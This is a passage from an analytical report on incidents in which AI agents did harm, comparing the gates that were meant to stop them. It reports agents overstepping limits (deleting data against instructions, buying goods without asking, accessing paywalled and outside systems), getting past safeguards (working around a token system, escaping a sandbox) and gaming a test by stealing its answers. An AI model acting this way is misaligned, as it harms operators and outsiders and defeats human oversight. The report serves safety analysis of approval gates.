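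Reuters' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already found other cases in which Claude worked around a fee or token restriction, some involving federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic says it has since added measures to block such actions.

Agents have also broken into companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had given them access. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape a sandbox and then broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. TechTarget's *When AI agents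 go rogue* (2026) lists similar incidents at Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

These break-ins are evidence against relying on a sandbox alone. They also expose a weakness in gates based on action type, because the models' assigned task was to break into a computer. To stop them, a gate would have had to check who owned the computer.

### The incidents side by side

The table leaves out the Swedish television series, which an agent probably didn't delete.

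| Incident | Action type | Gate or limit in place | Did it work? | Was the harm recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Deletion | Instruction to wait for approval | No | Not known |
| PocketOS | Deletion, using a token the agent found | Written rules for the model | No | Yes, from the host's backups |
| Web project | Deletion | None | – | Mostly |
| Options software | Deletion | Instruction to leave the originals alone | No | Not as far as is known |
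| Eggs | Payment | Agent meant to ask before buying | No | Refund not reported |
| Maintainer | Public message | Sandbox protecting the operator's data | Not for outsiders | No |
| Police tip | Message through a form | List of prohibited actions | No, because it omitted forms | Largely, because police flagged it as spam |
| AISI test | Messages, new accounts, malicious code | Maintainer's review of the code | Yes | No lasting harm found |
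| Georgia data | Access | Website's token system | No | Data already obtained, but little apparent harm |
| Anthropic's security tests | Access to outside systems | Supposed isolation from the internet | No, because of a setup error | Not known |
| OpenAI's security test | Access to an outside system | Sandbox | No, because of an unknown flaw | Not known |

In five of the 11 cases, the main protection was an instruction or a behaviour expected of the model, and it failed each time. The agent's software did not hold critical actions for approval by a person or a classifier in any of them. These incidents are good evidence against relying on instructions, but they provide little evidence about whether enforced gates on action types work. The one check that clearly worked belonged to the software project that received the malicious code, and the agent could not bypass it.

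In the payment and message incidents, the agent harmed or threatened people through channels it was free to use. Backups helped in two of the four deletion cases, but they could not have helped Shambaugh. This is a reason to check messages before the agent sends them.

### Why the counts give no rates

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a larger collection of incidents from the security company Cyera, reports 188 cases in which AI agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if customers find that number alarming. The cases could still be genuine, and if so, they support the view that agents can do damage without being attacked. But the total can't show how likely an agent is to do harm or which type of action most needs a gate.

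The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* describes Fowler's egg purchase and the missed confirmation in a short text and names the parties allegedly involved. It lists the grocery service Instacart and the model GPT-4 alongside OpenAI as alleged developers and deployers, although Instacart seems only to have taken the order. Anyone comparing payments with deletions would need consistent labels for the type of action, the gate and the outcome, and those labels would still cover only reported incidents.

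Calculating a rate also requires the number of times agents took that type of action. In an invented example, a collection contains 60 harmful deletions and six harmful payments. If agents made 100 million deletions and one million payments over the same period, the rate would be 0.6 per million deletions and six per million payments. Payments would be ten times as risky per action, although deletions make up most of the collection.

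Anthropic counted the transcripts it searched for break-ins, so a rate can be calculated, but it depends heavily on which transcripts are included. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from other kinds of work, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, or one in about 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, largely because the wider search included much work in which a break-in was unlikely. In the AISI test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. Those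 runs all used one hard challenge, with the internet open and the safeguards off.

Reporting distorts the counts further. Fowler writes for a national newspaper, Shambaugh has a blog, and AISI and the AI companies have staff who investigate incidents and publish their findings. A shopper who receives unwanted eggs may just ask for a refund. A company will soon notice that its database is gone, but it may never find out that its agent sent a customer a misleading email. When a gate stops a bad payment, there is usually nothing to report. Public collections therefore probably contain too many dramatic deletions relative to minor errors, and far too few of the mistakes that gates prevented.
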